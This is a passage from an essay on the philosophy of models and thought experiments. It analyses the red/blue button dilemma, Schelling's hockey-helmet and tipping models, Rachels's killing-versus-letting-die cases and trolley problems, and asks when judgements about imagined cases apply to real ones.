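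The results of the 2023 paper's own experiment also don't fully fit the belief explanation. Its 188 participants in Zurich played a public goods game under one of four names, and in a single play neither their contributions nor their guesses about others differed significantly by name. Contributions diverged only over ten further rounds, in which players saw the results and then joined new groups. They averaged 11.2 points out of 20 in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. Most of the Community name's benefit came from people who had already scored as generous on a separate test and who kept contributing. The paper suggests that the name encouraged them to act on values they already had, but warns that the sample was small. On balance, the evidence suggests that in two-player games the name affects choices mainly through beliefs, but it doesn't rule out an effect on preferences.

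### Unreliable answers, or sensible ones?

One reaction is that people's answers to the dilemma are unreliable. A commenter in *ten variations on red pill blue pill* argued that if two puzzles have the same structure, the correct decision is the same in both, so anyone whose answer changes with the description is making a mistake. The commenter added that the stakes are too high to excuse the mistake.

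Another commenter replied that the argument works only if the payoffs include everything relevant to the decision. They don't, because the result also depends on what other people choose, and the wording affects their choices.

Ana's case supports this. A new description can change how many people she expects to press blue without changing *w*, the value she puts on a stranger's life compared with her own. Suppose *w* is one half. If Urban's wording makes her 90% confident that at least 50 of the other 100 voters will press blue, the break-even value is about one ninth, well below one half, so she presses blue. If the blender version makes her 90% confident that fewer than 50 will walk in, the break-even value rises to about nine, so she stays out. Her values are the same in both cases, and the LessWrong writer who felt like a hypocrite may have been consistent too.

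A third commenter added that people who care about each other mainly need to settle on the same solution, whether that is unanimous red or a blue majority. Thomas Schelling explained how people can do this without talking, by choosing whatever stands out. A label or picture can make one option stand out even if everyone knows it has no other significance.

The defence works only if the other voters see the new wording too. If everyone on earth is looking at Urban's two buttons and a friend tells Ana to think of the blue one as a blender, she has learned nothing about what the others will do. Her expectations and her choice should stay the same, unless the comparison has exposed a mistake in her reasoning. Much of the online argument consisted of this kind of private redescription. People used the blender to argue that blue voters in the existing poll were fools, even though most voters in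 that poll had picked blue.

Ana would also need to know how far a new description moves other people, which can be hard to predict. When Liberman, Samuels and Ross asked people to predict how particular players would behave, the predictors badly underestimated the effect of the game's name. They relied on the players' reputations, which did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected. Ana could therefore be right to adjust for the wording but adjust by the wrong amount.

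The strict commenter eventually accepted that one may have to take into account how other people see a problem, but still refused to press a button called PEACE merely to rescue people misled by its name. By then the disagreement was less about wording than about *w*, and how much one owes to people who have put themselves in danger for a bad reason.

The share of people pressing blue in a single poll is a poor measure of altruism, because it mixes people's concern for others with their guesses about the vote. A new description can change the guesses alone, so individual answers that shift with the wording aren't necessarily irrational. YouGov asked people which button they would press but not what they expected others to press, and Wang and Zhang told the models to reply with a single letter, so neither set of results can separate concern for others from guesses about the vote. A better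 experiment, borrowing from Ellingsen and colleagues, would tell every participant that the rest of the world had already voted on Urban's buttons, with the results hidden. It would then describe the last vote to half of them as a button and to the other half as a blender. If the blender still put people off, their expectations about other voters could not be the reason.

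## What can a stripped-down model show that a full description cannot?

The blender and the PEACE button added vivid details to a choice without changing its basic structure. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling instead started with a magazine report full of names, injuries and excuses, and removed almost all of the detail.

After a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, *Newsweek* gave several reasons why players still wouldn't choose to wear helmets. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule from opponents. One admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Don Awrey announced that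 he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Boston's television viewers knew he didn't. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) says that players skate without helmets when the choice is theirs, yet almost always favour a rule requiring them when they vote in secret ballots.

### Two lines on a graph

Schelling's diagram has one line for each of two options. The horizontal axis shows the share of other people choosing one of them, and the height of each line shows the payoff for choosing that option at that share. Schelling assumed that everyone has the same payoffs and that only the number of people choosing each option matters, not who they are.

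We can apply this to hockey with some invented numbers. Suppose that playing without a helmet gives a player an edge worth 2, entirely at the other players' expense, and adds a risk of injury that lowers his payoff by 1. Let *x* be the share of players without helmets. A player with a helmet loses 2*x* to those without, so his payoff is −2*x*. A player without one also loses 2*x*, but he gains 2 from his edge and loses 1 from the risk of injury, so his payoff is 1 − 2*x*.

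The payoff line for going without a helmet is always one unit above the line for wearing one, so going without is strictly dominant. When everybody goes without, the advantages cancel out, the injuries remain, and each player gets −1. Each would get 0 if everybody wore a helmet, so this is a prisoner's dilemma involving the whole league.

The graph also shows the cases in between, which a two-player table cannot show. Schelling was interested in the smallest group that could benefit by cooperating while everyone else carried on. Helmet wearers do better than −1 once fewer than half the players are bareheaded. If 60% wear helmets, they get −0.8 each and the other 40% get 0.2 each. The 60% might resent the rest, but they are still better off than when nobody wore a helmet.

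### When the lines cross

The player who went without a helmet because "the other guys" did doesn't quite fit this graph, in which a player goes without no matter what the others do. His remark makes more sense if helmets have no effect on play but bareheaded players mock anyone who wears one. Suppose wearing a helmet still has a payoff of −2*x*, this time because of the mockery, while going without always has a payoff of −1 because of the risk of injury.

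| Share without helmets | Wearing a helmet | Going without, if it gives an edge | Going without, if the only problem is ridicule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 25% | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 100% | −2 | −1 | −1 |

With ridicule, the lines cross at 50%. If more than half the players are bareheaded, a player does better to join them, and if fewer than half are, he does better to wear a helmet. So there are two equilibria, one in which nobody wears a helmet and one in which everybody does, and the crossing is the tipping point between them. Everybody prefers the equilibrium with helmets, but a league without them will stay that way until enough players switch together "to get over the hump", as Schelling put it.

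Both versions can produce a league in which everyone plays bareheaded, gets −1 and would vote for a helmet rule. But they differ in whether the league must keep enforcing that rule. If going without a helmet gives an edge, players will take theirs off as soon as the league stops checking. If the only problem is ridicule, the league could drop the rule once everyone had switched, and players would keep their helmets on. Schelling thought this distinction mattered more than whether a situation counts as a prisoner's dilemma. A reporter could describe every injury and every argument in the locker room without revealing it.

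When the button dilemma is drawn on this kind of graph for a selfish voter, red is a flat line at 1, while blue stays at 0 until the blue share passes half and then jumps to 1. The lines meet but never cross, so there is no tipping point like the one in the ridicule version.

### How one game turns into another

Schelling also showed that the prisoner's dilemma and the tipping problem can be the same situation with different numbers of people. One of his examples was citizens' band radio, which is more useful the more people have it, and helps even people without one, since they can ask a neighbour to send a message. Suppose a radio costs 100. For every radio in the district, each owner gets a benefit of 2 and everyone else gets 1.

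In a district of 200 people, everyone owning a radio is worth 300 to each person, and nobody would gain by giving theirs up. Nobody owning a radio is also an equilibrium, because the first buyer would pay 100 for almost nothing. The tipping point is about 100 owners.

In a district of 80, universal ownership is worth 60 to each person, which is better than having no radios. But a person who gave up their radio would get 79 from their neighbours' sets, so everyone has a reason to drop out, and the district faces a prisoner's dilemma. In a district of 40, universal ownership would leave each person 20 worse off than having no radios, so people have no reason to cooperate.

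Schelling therefore called the many-person prisoner's dilemma a "truncated dual equilibrium", meaning a tipping problem without enough people to reach the tipping point. (This works only if the payoffs depend on the number of people who join. It fails if they depend on the share, as in the helmet example.)

Three real districts would also differ in income, terrain and friendliness, and any of these might seem to explain why only one was full of radios. The simplified model holds these other factors constant, which nobody could do with real districts, and shows that population alone would be enough to explain the result.

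### Why an invented world might teach us something

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question using another of Schelling's models, from his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. The reader scatters dimes and pennies over a board of 64 squares, leaving some empty. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are the same kind of coin. Otherwise, the reader moves it to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Each move may leave other coins with too few neighbours of their own kind, so the reader carries on until no coin needs to move. The board tends to end up sharply segregated, even though quite mixed neighbourhoods would satisfy the rule. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, reports that he tried this on a computer and that Schelling was right.

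The coins can stand for Black and white residents of American cities, but no American city is a checkerboard. Allan Gibbard and Hal Varian, whom Sugden quotes, suggested in 1978 that models like this are caricatures, which exaggerate or isolate some feature of reality to draw attention to it. The helmet graph can exaggerate the advantage of playing bareheaded, but it would be a poor caricature of hockey if there were no such advantage. Sugden thinks the comparison is helpful but incomplete, because we still need a reason to believe a simple picture, however easy it is to grasp.

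Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, compares models to laboratory experiments. A chemist purifies a substance to find out what it does without contamination. In the same way, a modeller uses assumptions to exclude some factors and see the effect of those that remain, which is called isolation. Modellers often do this through idealisation, which means assuming something they know to be false. For example, Mäki says economists assume that buyers have perfect information in order to leave out the search for information. Similarly, treating all the hockey players as identical rules out differences in skill and courage as causes of the result.

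Sugden doubts that isolation is the right description of the checkerboard. He asks what one would have to seal off to turn a real city, such as Norwich, into a grid of identical squares. Schelling made the grid up, much as a novelist makes up a town, rather than removing things from a real city. Sugden thinks we should judge it in a similar way, by asking whether such a place could exist given what we know about how people behave. If it could, we can reason from it as we do from real cities, in the way that someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland.

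Mäki replies that isolation describes what a finished model achieves, not how somebody built it, so Schelling could invent a city and still isolate a mechanism. That seems right, and it makes the two accounts compatible. The modeller still has to check that the mechanism in the model resembles one in the real city, on Mäki's account, or that the assumptions fit what we know about people, on Sugden's.

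The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that even a minimal model, which he defines as one that isn't similar to the real world and doesn't follow any accepted regularities, can change how confident we should be that something is necessary or impossible. Someone might believe that sharp segregation must come from government policy or from a strong dislike of mixed neighbourhoods, but the checkerboard ends up segregated without either. Schelling claimed at least this much for it when he wrote, in a passage that Sugden quotes, that such exercises can discredit propositions that begin "It stands to reason that".

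The other models in this debate can also show that people's choices don't always reveal their motives. The players in the helmet graph all refuse helmets even though they all mind being injured, so real athletes who refuse helmets may mind too. A red majority in the button dilemma wouldn't prove that most people are selfish, because pessimism about the vote can be enough to make someone choose red, as with Ana.

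How realistic a counterexample must be depends on the claim it is meant to refute. A single consistent counterexample, however odd, refutes the claim that one thing *follows* from another. If the claim is that real cities can't become segregated in a certain way, a model made of coins on a board refutes it only if the model represents something that could happen in a real city. According to Grüne-Yanoff, people treat a model as a relevant possibility when they find it credible. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, argues that nobody has yet shown why credibility should be good evidence of possibility. A story can seem coherent because nobody has noticed what would prevent it.

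### Which assumptions are doing the work?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has a more damaging objection, although she defends unrealistic models. Her essay in *The Experiment in the History of Economics* compares a good model to Galileo's experiments with balls rolling down a slope. Galileo made the slope as smooth as he could because he wanted to find out what gravity does without friction, so the roughness of real hills is not a flaw in his experiment. An economic model can be unrealistic for the same good reason.

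Economists have few general principles to reason from, such as the assumption that people pursue what they see as their own interests, and these alone do not produce interesting conclusions. So they add assumptions about the number of people, the options available and the form of the payoffs. The result may then depend on these additions and not just on the process the model was meant to isolate. Cartwright (2009), in *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?*, concludes that any leap from such a model to a real situation "seems a bad bet".

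The usual way to test a stripped-down model is to change its assumptions and see whether the result survives. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) argue in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* that economists do this when they refine their models, and that it gives them real evidence. The helmet graph is simple enough to test this way by hand, starting with the version in which going without a helmet gives an advantage worth 2.

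The result doesn't depend on the players being identical. The earlier version assumed that the risk of injury lowers every player's payoff by exactly 1. Suppose instead that the reduction varies evenly across the league from 0 to 2. The edge from playing without a helmet still outweighs the risk for practically everyone, so the whole league plays without helmets, although everybody with any risk at all would be better off if all wore them.

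If the cost instead varies from 0 to 4, the half of the league with a cost above 2 will wear helmets, and each of them gets −1 because of the bareheaded half. A compulsory helmet rule would raise them to 0. It would also help bareheaded players with a cost between 1 and 2, but it would hurt those with a cost below 1, who currently get more than 0. Three quarters of the players would still vote for the rule, but it would no longer benefit everyone.

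Finally, suppose players go bareheaded because it is more comfortable. The comfort is worth 2 to each player and has no effect on anyone else. If the risk of injury subtracts 1, every player goes bareheaded and ends up with 1, and a helmet rule would make them all worse off. The dilemma has disappeared, so the original result depends on players gaining at each other's expense, which is the mechanism the model was meant to isolate.

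In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet modeled a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is independently right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, for example, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

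In *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, a lecture at Oxford, Cartwright (2025) describes what happens when Robert Goodin and Christian List relax Condorcet's assumptions. Voters don't need to be equally reliable, as long as their average chance of being right is above a half. The theorem also extends to votes with many options, where the correct answer can be the most likely winner even though each voter picks it well under half the time. Some kinds of influence between voters are harmless, but others are not. If 100 of the 101 voters copy the other one, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

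Robustness analysis can still miss an assumption that nobody thinks to change. All the helmet variations above gave players two options, and Schelling showed that a third can change the outcome. In the ridicule version, suppose players can also wear a thin padded cap that nobody notices or mocks. It prevents only a tenth of the harm, so its payoff is always −0.9. In a league without helmets, the cap is slightly better than a bare head, so players start to switch. Once fewer than 45% are bareheaded, a proper helmet becomes better than a cap, and eventually everyone wears one. Nobody wears a cap in the end, but without it the players would have stayed bareheaded.

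Mäki, drawing on work by Emrah Aydinonat, notes that segregation appears on the checkerboard only if there are enough squares and coins, and enough empty space for the coins to move.

Even a result that held under every variation would only be a result about models. Sugden suggests that theorists like robustness partly because they can check it without leaving "the world of models". Replacing the board's squares with triangles or hexagons can show that the squares aren't responsible for the segregation, but it can't show that people in Cleveland move house according to the rule used to move the coins.

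### From "can" to "did"

Cartwright's lecture recommends claiming less. An exact result holds only in what she calls a small world, where we know how to handle every factor that matters and how to calculate their combined effect. The button dilemma is a small world because Urban's rules leave out everything else, but a hockey league is not. For large worlds, she proposes turning exact results into tendency principles, which describe what a factor tends to contribute rather than what will happen. In the helmet example, the tendency might be that people who can gain an edge at each other's expense take more risks than they would agree to as a group. Other factors may outweigh that tendency in a real league, so anyone applying it needs to know about them too. The principle must also have passed the robustness tests, or it may only describe the assumptions Cartwright warned about.

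Mäki similarly distinguishes explaining why something happened, which requires identifying the actual cause, from explaining how it could have happened, which requires only a mechanism capable of producing it. He thinks Schelling's checkerboard explains only how something could have happened. Sugden had read Schelling as pointing to real causes in real cities, but later wrote that he regretted calling that modelling strategy clearly realist.

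Philosophers used to treat an account of how something could happen mainly as a step towards finding out how it did. In *Modeling the Possible*, a 2025 collection, Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues describe a considerable shift over the past decade towards taking the study of possibilities seriously in its own right. They report an argument by Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff that false assumptions may do less harm when a model is about something that never happened. For example, if the question is whether a third option such as the padded cap could ever free a league from a bad equilibrium, there is no actual league for the model to misdescribe. But Knuuttila and colleagues also discuss John Norton, who is suspicious of this kind of talk about possibility and thinks we should call something possible only if the evidence allows it. On his view, somebody would still have to check whether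 players could wear such a cap unnoticed.

The helmet model supports a conditional claim. If playing bareheaded gives each player an edge at the others' expense, and the edge is worth more to him than the added risk, then a whole league can end up bareheaded even though every player would rather that all wore helmets. This can be proved without any evidence about hockey. To say that it could have happened in the league of 1969, we would need some reason to think that helmets put players at a disadvantage, and the players' belief that they did is a start. To say that it *did* happen, we would also have to rule out ridicule and vanity, which *Newsweek* mentioned as well, because ridicule alone could have produced the same bare heads and the same votes for a rule.

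## When does a moral judgement about an imagined case carry over to a real one?

A moral judgement about an imagined case carries over to a real one only if the reasons behind it also apply there, with roughly the same force. A historian could check whether hockey players in 1969 really gained an edge by going without helmets, but no similar check can show that a choice that would be wrong in a thought experiment about a button would also be wrong in a hospital. Philosophers have a standard method for identifying the reasons behind a judgement, but they disagree about how widely its results apply.

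### Two drownings

The method is to describe two cases that match in every respect but one, judge both, and attribute any difference in judgement to that feature. Rachels (1975) used it in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* against a rule that most doctors seemed to accept. The American Medical Association had declared in 1973 that doctors could stop extraordinary treatment of a dying patient but could never intentionally kill one. Rachels thought many people accepted this distinction because they believed killing is worse in itself than letting someone die.

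In Rachels's first case, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He sneaks into the bathroom, drowns the child and makes it look like an accident. In the second case, Jones has the same motive and the same plan, but as he walks in, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the child's head back under, but he doesn't need to. Rachels thinks Jones behaved no better than Smith. If killing were worse in itself than letting someone die, Jones could defend himself by saying that he only let the child die, and Rachels considers that defence grotesque.

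Rachels then applies the result to doctors. They don't act for personal gain, but he argues that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons. He says people might think killing is worse because most of the killings they hear about are murders, while most of the cases of letting die involve humane doctors, so they mistake the badness of the murderer's motive for the badness of killing itself.

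The philosopher Frances Kamm defends artificial cases because real ones rarely differ in only one respect. Someone deciding whether to give to Oxfam might doubt that the money will help, or that rich people owe anything to distant children. Kamm's imaginary child-saving machine separates these doubts, as a contributor to AskPhilosophers (2007) explained. The machine is certain to work, so anyone who still hesitates must be unsure about the duty to help.

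### Is the comparison fair?

In 2016 the philosopher James Wilson distinguished a moral thought experiment's internal validity from its external validity, which is how well its result holds in other settings. He considered external validity harder to achieve, but Rachels's pair of cases also has problems with internal validity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several objections, including Scott Hill's point that Jones can either kill his cousin or let him die, while Smith cannot merely let his cousin die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway. Hill judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But somebody who bothers to kill a child who is already drowning may also seem crueller, which could explain the judgement just as well.

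Kamm tests the original pair by asking whether it would be permissible to kill the man responsible if that were the only way to bring the child back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones. If she is right, the two men differ morally in a way that most people miss when they only ask which of them behaved worse.

Warren Quinn makes a related point about justification. The police can enter a home on weaker grounds than a neighbour can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. Similarly, killing may need a much stronger justification than letting die, even if the two are equally bad when unjustified. Smith and Jones have no justification, so comparing them can't show how much justification a doctor would need.

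The button dilemma has the same problem, because Urban asked people which button they *would* press. Someone could press red and still admire people who press blue, or press blue without blaming people who press red. The poll therefore can't distinguish people who think pressing blue goes beyond duty, a view Kreuder discusses, from people who think pressing red is wrong.

Brun (2017) notes in *Thought Experiments in Ethics* that a scenario can also include too little detail to have a definite answer. Readers then fill in the gaps. One person imagines eight billion competent adults and presses red, while another imagines a nursery and presses blue. They may agree about what people owe each other and still argue because they are judging different cases.

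### From the bathtub to the road

Shelly Kagan argued in 1988 that even if Rachels's pair of cases is fair, and Smith and Jones really are equally bad, we can't conclude that killing is never worse than letting die. To draw that conclusion, we have to assume that each feature of an act makes its own fixed contribution to how wrong the act is, and that we add up the contributions. Kagan called this the additive assumption and asked why we should add them instead of, say, multiplying them.

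Another pair of cases, similar to one Philippa Foot used, shows why this matters. A driver is rushing five badly injured people to hospital. In one version, a man is trapped on the only road, and the driver runs him over. In the other, a man trapped beside the road will die unless the driver stops to help, and the driver carries on. Running the man over seems much worse, although the number of deaths and the driver's motive are the same.

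We can give the features invented wrongness scores of 10 for malice, 6 for killing and 2 for letting die. The table compares adding the scores with a rule that an act is exactly as wrong as its worst feature.

| Act | Malice | Killing or letting die | Sum | Worst feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith drowns his cousin | 10 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Jones watches his cousin drown | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| The driver runs the man over | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
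| The driver passes the man by | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If we add the scores, Smith and Jones can be equally bad only if killing and letting die have the same score, which would make the driver's two acts equally bad too. Under the worst-feature rule, Smith and Jones are equally bad but the driver's two acts are not. Even if nobody believes this rule, its coherence is enough to show that the same feature can make a large difference on the road and none in the bathtub.

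Kamm, a leading defender of comparing cases, also accepts that a feature's moral weight can vary with context. She calls this the principle of contextual interaction. Comparing cases can still refute general claims. If Smith and Jones are equally bad, it is false that killing always makes an act worse. But Rachels needs the stronger claim that killing never does, or at least that it doesn't in hospitals.

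Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives everyday examples of wholes whose value isn't the sum of the values of their parts, such as a disgusting dish made from tasty ingredients. Brown also doubts that this always matters, since it may sometimes be possible to choose values for the parts that add up to the right total. That wouldn't help Rachels much, because if we can only choose the values after judging the whole act, we can't use the values from the bathtub case to judge the hospital case.

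In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, Jonathan Dancy calls it hopeless to extract principles from imaginary cases and apply them to real ones. A story mentions only a few features, while a real case has many more, and any of them might change the verdict. Brun replies that an analogy only has to support a conclusion, not prove it. This seems right, but anyone who uses the analogy then also has to look for differences in the real case.

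### Omissions, false assumptions and certain outcomes

Onora O'Neill distinguishes two ways a description can simplify the real world. Abstraction leaves facts out without denying them, while idealisation assumes something false. For example, a ferry safety rule that doesn't mention age applies to passengers of every age, but a rule designed on the assumption that all passengers can swim might lead to some of them drowning.

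Urban's wording is abstract in O'Neill's sense because it leaves out age. Everyone in the world must vote, so toddlers must too. A reader who pictures only voters who understand the rules is idealising, and their verdict may not apply to groups that include small children.

Charles Mills used O'Neill's distinction to criticise political philosophers who start by imagining a just society of equals and leave racism and other oppression for later. Mills argued that this simplification isn't neutral, because principles designed for a society with no history of injustice give little guidance on repairing a society that has one, and ignoring that history suits the people who benefited from it. In the button dilemma, everyone has one vote and nobody has wronged anybody. Even if strangers in that position owe each other equal consideration, it doesn't follow that a factory owner and the people the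 factory has poisoned should accept equal risks to clean up the river.

Barbara Fried objects that the person at the switch in a trolley problem knows exactly who will die on each track, whereas most real decisions that endanger people, such as building bridges or approving drugs, create small risks for people nobody can identify in advance. If 10,000 people work on a bridge and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying, the engineer should expect two deaths. A principle against killing one person to save five doesn't settle whether to build the bridge, and a ban on any act that might kill someone would rule out nearly all construction.

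The button dilemma partly avoids Fried's objection, because voters don't know what the vote total will be. But its rules still make red perfectly safe, unlike most real precautions.

A separate worry is that imagined cases can be too strange. Jakob Elster asked in 2011 how outlandish they can be, and Brun discusses two of the objections to outlandish cases. One is that moral principles are meant to guide people in this world, so it doesn't matter if they fail in another. Brun accepts this for practical rules, but not for principles that are supposed to hold everywhere. The other objection is that our intuitions are unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Brun answers that bizarre questions can have easy answers. For example, if a person splits in two, and everyone then splits twice more, there are eight people. Intuition becomes unreliable when the strange part of a story removes something we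 need to judge it.

By this test, the buttons are strange because nobody has experience guessing how eight billion people will vote in a secret ballot on their own survival. People do have plenty of experience deciding whether to take a risk for somebody else, so their views about what they owe a stranger may be more reliable than their confidence that blue will win.

### What defenders reply

In *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics*, Adrian Walsh (2011) argues that critics worry too much about whether a thought experiment is realistic, and that its legitimacy depends mainly on the argument around it. That argument must be logically sound and must recognise that practical moral problems depend on how the world happens to be. For example, if somebody says that eating meat is wrong because it involves killing animals, imagining a future in which all meat grows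 in vats is a poor reply, because the claim was about the meat people eat now.

Walsh distinguishes four uses of thought experiments: refuting a universal claim, supporting a general one, separating factors that usually occur together, and offering a new way to see a stale debate. As with economic models, how closely a case must resemble reality depends on its use. An odd case can refute a universal claim, but an argument that a real policy is right needs a case that resembles the policy's actual circumstances.

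The ticking-bomb case shows how people can confuse testing a moral principle with judging a policy. A terrorist has hidden a bomb that will kill thousands, and the only way to find out how to defuse it is to torture him. Henry Shue used the case in 1978 to show that torture could be permissible in exceptional circumstances. Anyone who accepts that judgement must give up the claim that torture could never be permissible. But *Defusing Dangers of Imaginary Cases* (2012) argues that the scenario has no value as a counterexample to policies against torture. One reason to agree is that a policy must also cover interrogators who have arrested the wrong man or are mistaken about the bomb, and the story rules out both mistakes.

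Stoner and Swartwood's *In Defense of the Trolley Method* (2025) defends fanciful examples against Guy Crain's recent criticism. They agree that philosophers sometimes misuse such examples, but deny that their routine use has the faults Crain describes.

Sartori (2023), in *Putting the 'Experiment' back into the 'Thought Experiment'*, defines external validity more precisely for scientific cases. Galileo imagined a ball rolling down one side of a V-shaped track and up the other. Without friction, it always climbs back to its starting height. If the far side is flat, the ball never reaches that height, so it rolls forever. No real ball does this, but we can translate the result into the claim that a body would keep moving if no force acted on it, which is true of real bodies. Sartori calls the rule for this translation a key. A thought experiment is externally valid for a particular target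 if the target has the translated property, even if the imagined scene looks nothing like it.

Sartori limits this account to science, because it isn't clear that moral thought experiments represent anything. Nobody can measure the wrongness of pressing red the way physicists measure the speed of a ball. But part of the account can be adapted to moral cases. For example, Peter Singer's case of the child drowning in a pond can be translated into the conditional claim that if people can prevent a death by making a trivial sacrifice, they ought to do so. Whether a particular donation would prevent a death, and how much the donor would miss the money, are factual questions.

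The "ought" needs a different kind of support. Singer originally used the pond to illustrate a principle that he defended separately. Brun relies on reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and judgements about cases until the two fit together. A judgement about one case can show that something has to change, but not whether to give up the principle or the judgement.

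### Restoring the children and their parents

We can test the button dilemma by adding back the real-world features it leaves out, one at a time. A feature changes the moral question if it affects who is in danger and why, what Ana can do about it, or what she owes the people in danger. Otherwise it is a distraction. Brun's example of a missing detail is whether the violinist in a famous thought experiment about abortion likes eggplant casserole.

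Urban's rules already include toddlers, as Pirate Wires reported, so putting them back into the example only makes this explicit. Suppose 20 of the 101 voters are toddlers, and ten of them happen to press blue. If every adult presses red, those ten die. At least 41 of the 81 adults would have to press blue to save them.

Kreuder suggests that the dilemma may really be about whether to risk our lives for people whose own irrational decision put them in danger. The toddlers change that question because they haven't chosen to take a risk. Someone who wouldn't risk much for a reckless adult might risk a good deal for a toddler, which would raise *w*, the value Ana puts on another person's life compared with her own. A higher *w* still wouldn't settle her choice, because if she expects only 20 of the other adults to press blue, joining them would add her death to theirs without saving any children.

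A poster in *Red button or blue button dilemma* presses blue because children and others couldn't be brought to press red, and refuses to "condemn them to death". That phrase implies that pressing red is killing. One test for telling killing from letting die is to ask what would have happened if the person who acted had never existed. Suppose exactly 50 of the other 100 voters press blue and Ana presses red. Without Ana, the blue voters would still have died, because 50 out of 100 is not a majority, so by this test she lets them die rather than killing them.

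But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a serious problem with the test. In its example, a Gestapo officer tortures somebody to death, and a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home. The test implies that the officer merely allowed the death, which is absurd.

Rachels's method might be more useful here. We can compare Urban's version with one in which anybody who doesn't press a button counts as red. The outcomes are the same, but Ana can now choose red by sitting still. If she is no less responsible for the 50 deaths in that version, any wrong in pressing red doesn't come from moving her finger. Kagan's warning still applies, so this wouldn't show that action and inaction are always equivalent.

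Letting parents advise their children changes Urban's rules and removes much of the reason for pressing blue, because parents can make their children safe by telling them to press red. It also raises the question of what a parent should advise, which Ana didn't face when she voted alone. Suppose she has a daughter who will press whatever Ana tells her to, and Ana thinks every blue total from 0 to 99 among the other 99 voters is equally likely.

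| Ana's plan | Expected deaths in her family | Other lives saved on average, compared with both pressing red |
|---|---|---|
| Both press red | 0 | 0 |
| Ana presses blue, her daughter red | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both press blue | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If both press blue, blue wins as long as at least 49 of the others press it. The two of them therefore have a 49% chance of dying together, and their presses change the result if exactly 49 or 50 of the others press blue.

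The two blue plans are morally very different, although in expected deaths both exchange almost exactly one life for one life. If the daughter joins in, half of the expected family deaths are hers, as the last row shows. Ana might be entitled to risk her own life for strangers, but it is much harder to argue that she may risk her daughter's.

### The builder and the aftermath

Brun describes a complaint, which he associates with Allen Wood, that trolley problems ask whether to throw the switch when the more important question is who was responsible for the disaster. The same complaint could be made about the buttons, since somebody must have built them. Trolley problems also exclude sensible answers, such as trying to save everyone. The usual reply is that people who raise these objections are changing the subject.

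Whether the builder's guilt matters to Ana's decision depends on what she can do. If he has vanished and nobody can disconnect the buttons, his guilt doesn't affect her options or the likely vote, though we might want to punish him afterwards. If he lives next door and she has an hour before the vote, she can also try to get him to disconnect them.

A third option can also change a moral judgement about the other two, even if hardly anyone would choose it. Judith Jarvis Thomson had earlier held that a bystander may turn the trolley towards one person to save five. She reconsidered in 2008 after imagining a third track, on which the bystander could turn the trolley towards himself. She argued that people who wouldn't make that sacrifice aren't entitled to impose it on a stranger, and that turning the trolley towards the stranger is wrong even without the third track. Fitzpatrick replied that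 no one is morally required to make such an extreme sacrifice, but that the reasons to reduce the number of deaths remain strong.

Ana's third option could be much easier to take than Thomson's. If knocking on the builder's door might save everybody, pressing red without knocking first looks much worse than pressing red when there is no third option. Pressing blue without knocking first isn't especially admirable either.

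The story also ends once the votes are counted. Kreuder reports an argument that if all the blue voters died, the world would lose its most considerate people and become unpleasant and uncooperative for the survivors. That isn't certain, since considerate pessimists may press red too. But losing nearly half the population would endanger the survivors whatever their characters, because so many doctors, farmers and engineers would be dead.

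Suppose each red voter has a one-in-five chance of dying in the chaos if blue loses. With 101 voters and every count from 0 to 100 equally likely among the other 100, pressing blue increases Ana's risk of death by about 0.39 instead of 0.50, because red is no longer safe. Her vote has a 1-in-101 chance of being pivotal, in which case pressing blue saves 50 blue voters and an average of ten other red voters. Pressing blue therefore saves about 0.59 other lives on average. She should press blue if she values a stranger's life at more than about two thirds of her own. In Urban's version, the threshold is the full value of her own life. The aftermath can therefore change the answer for someone who was close to undecided.

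### A feud within a feud

The clan story on LessWrong restores many features at once. Clan Auran has an ancient feud with Clan Irgentum. On the eve of the annual Day of Vengeance, Aurans who plan to march paint their spears blue, and those who plan to stay at home paint theirs red. If most of the clan marches, the enemy will flee and nobody in the clan will die. If only a minority marches, the enemy will kill all the marchers.

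The story explains why some people will choose blue whatever happens. A few are young and rash, and others are bitter about old injuries. The narrator's cousin will march because her sister, who lost her husband and child in the last raid, is certain to go. Other relatives will march to protect those who are marching to protect somebody else. This is a believable account of how a few reckless choices could draw in many careful people, which Urban's wording does not explain. The narrator would rather persuade the hotheads to stay home, but the cousin says it is too late to change more than a few minds.

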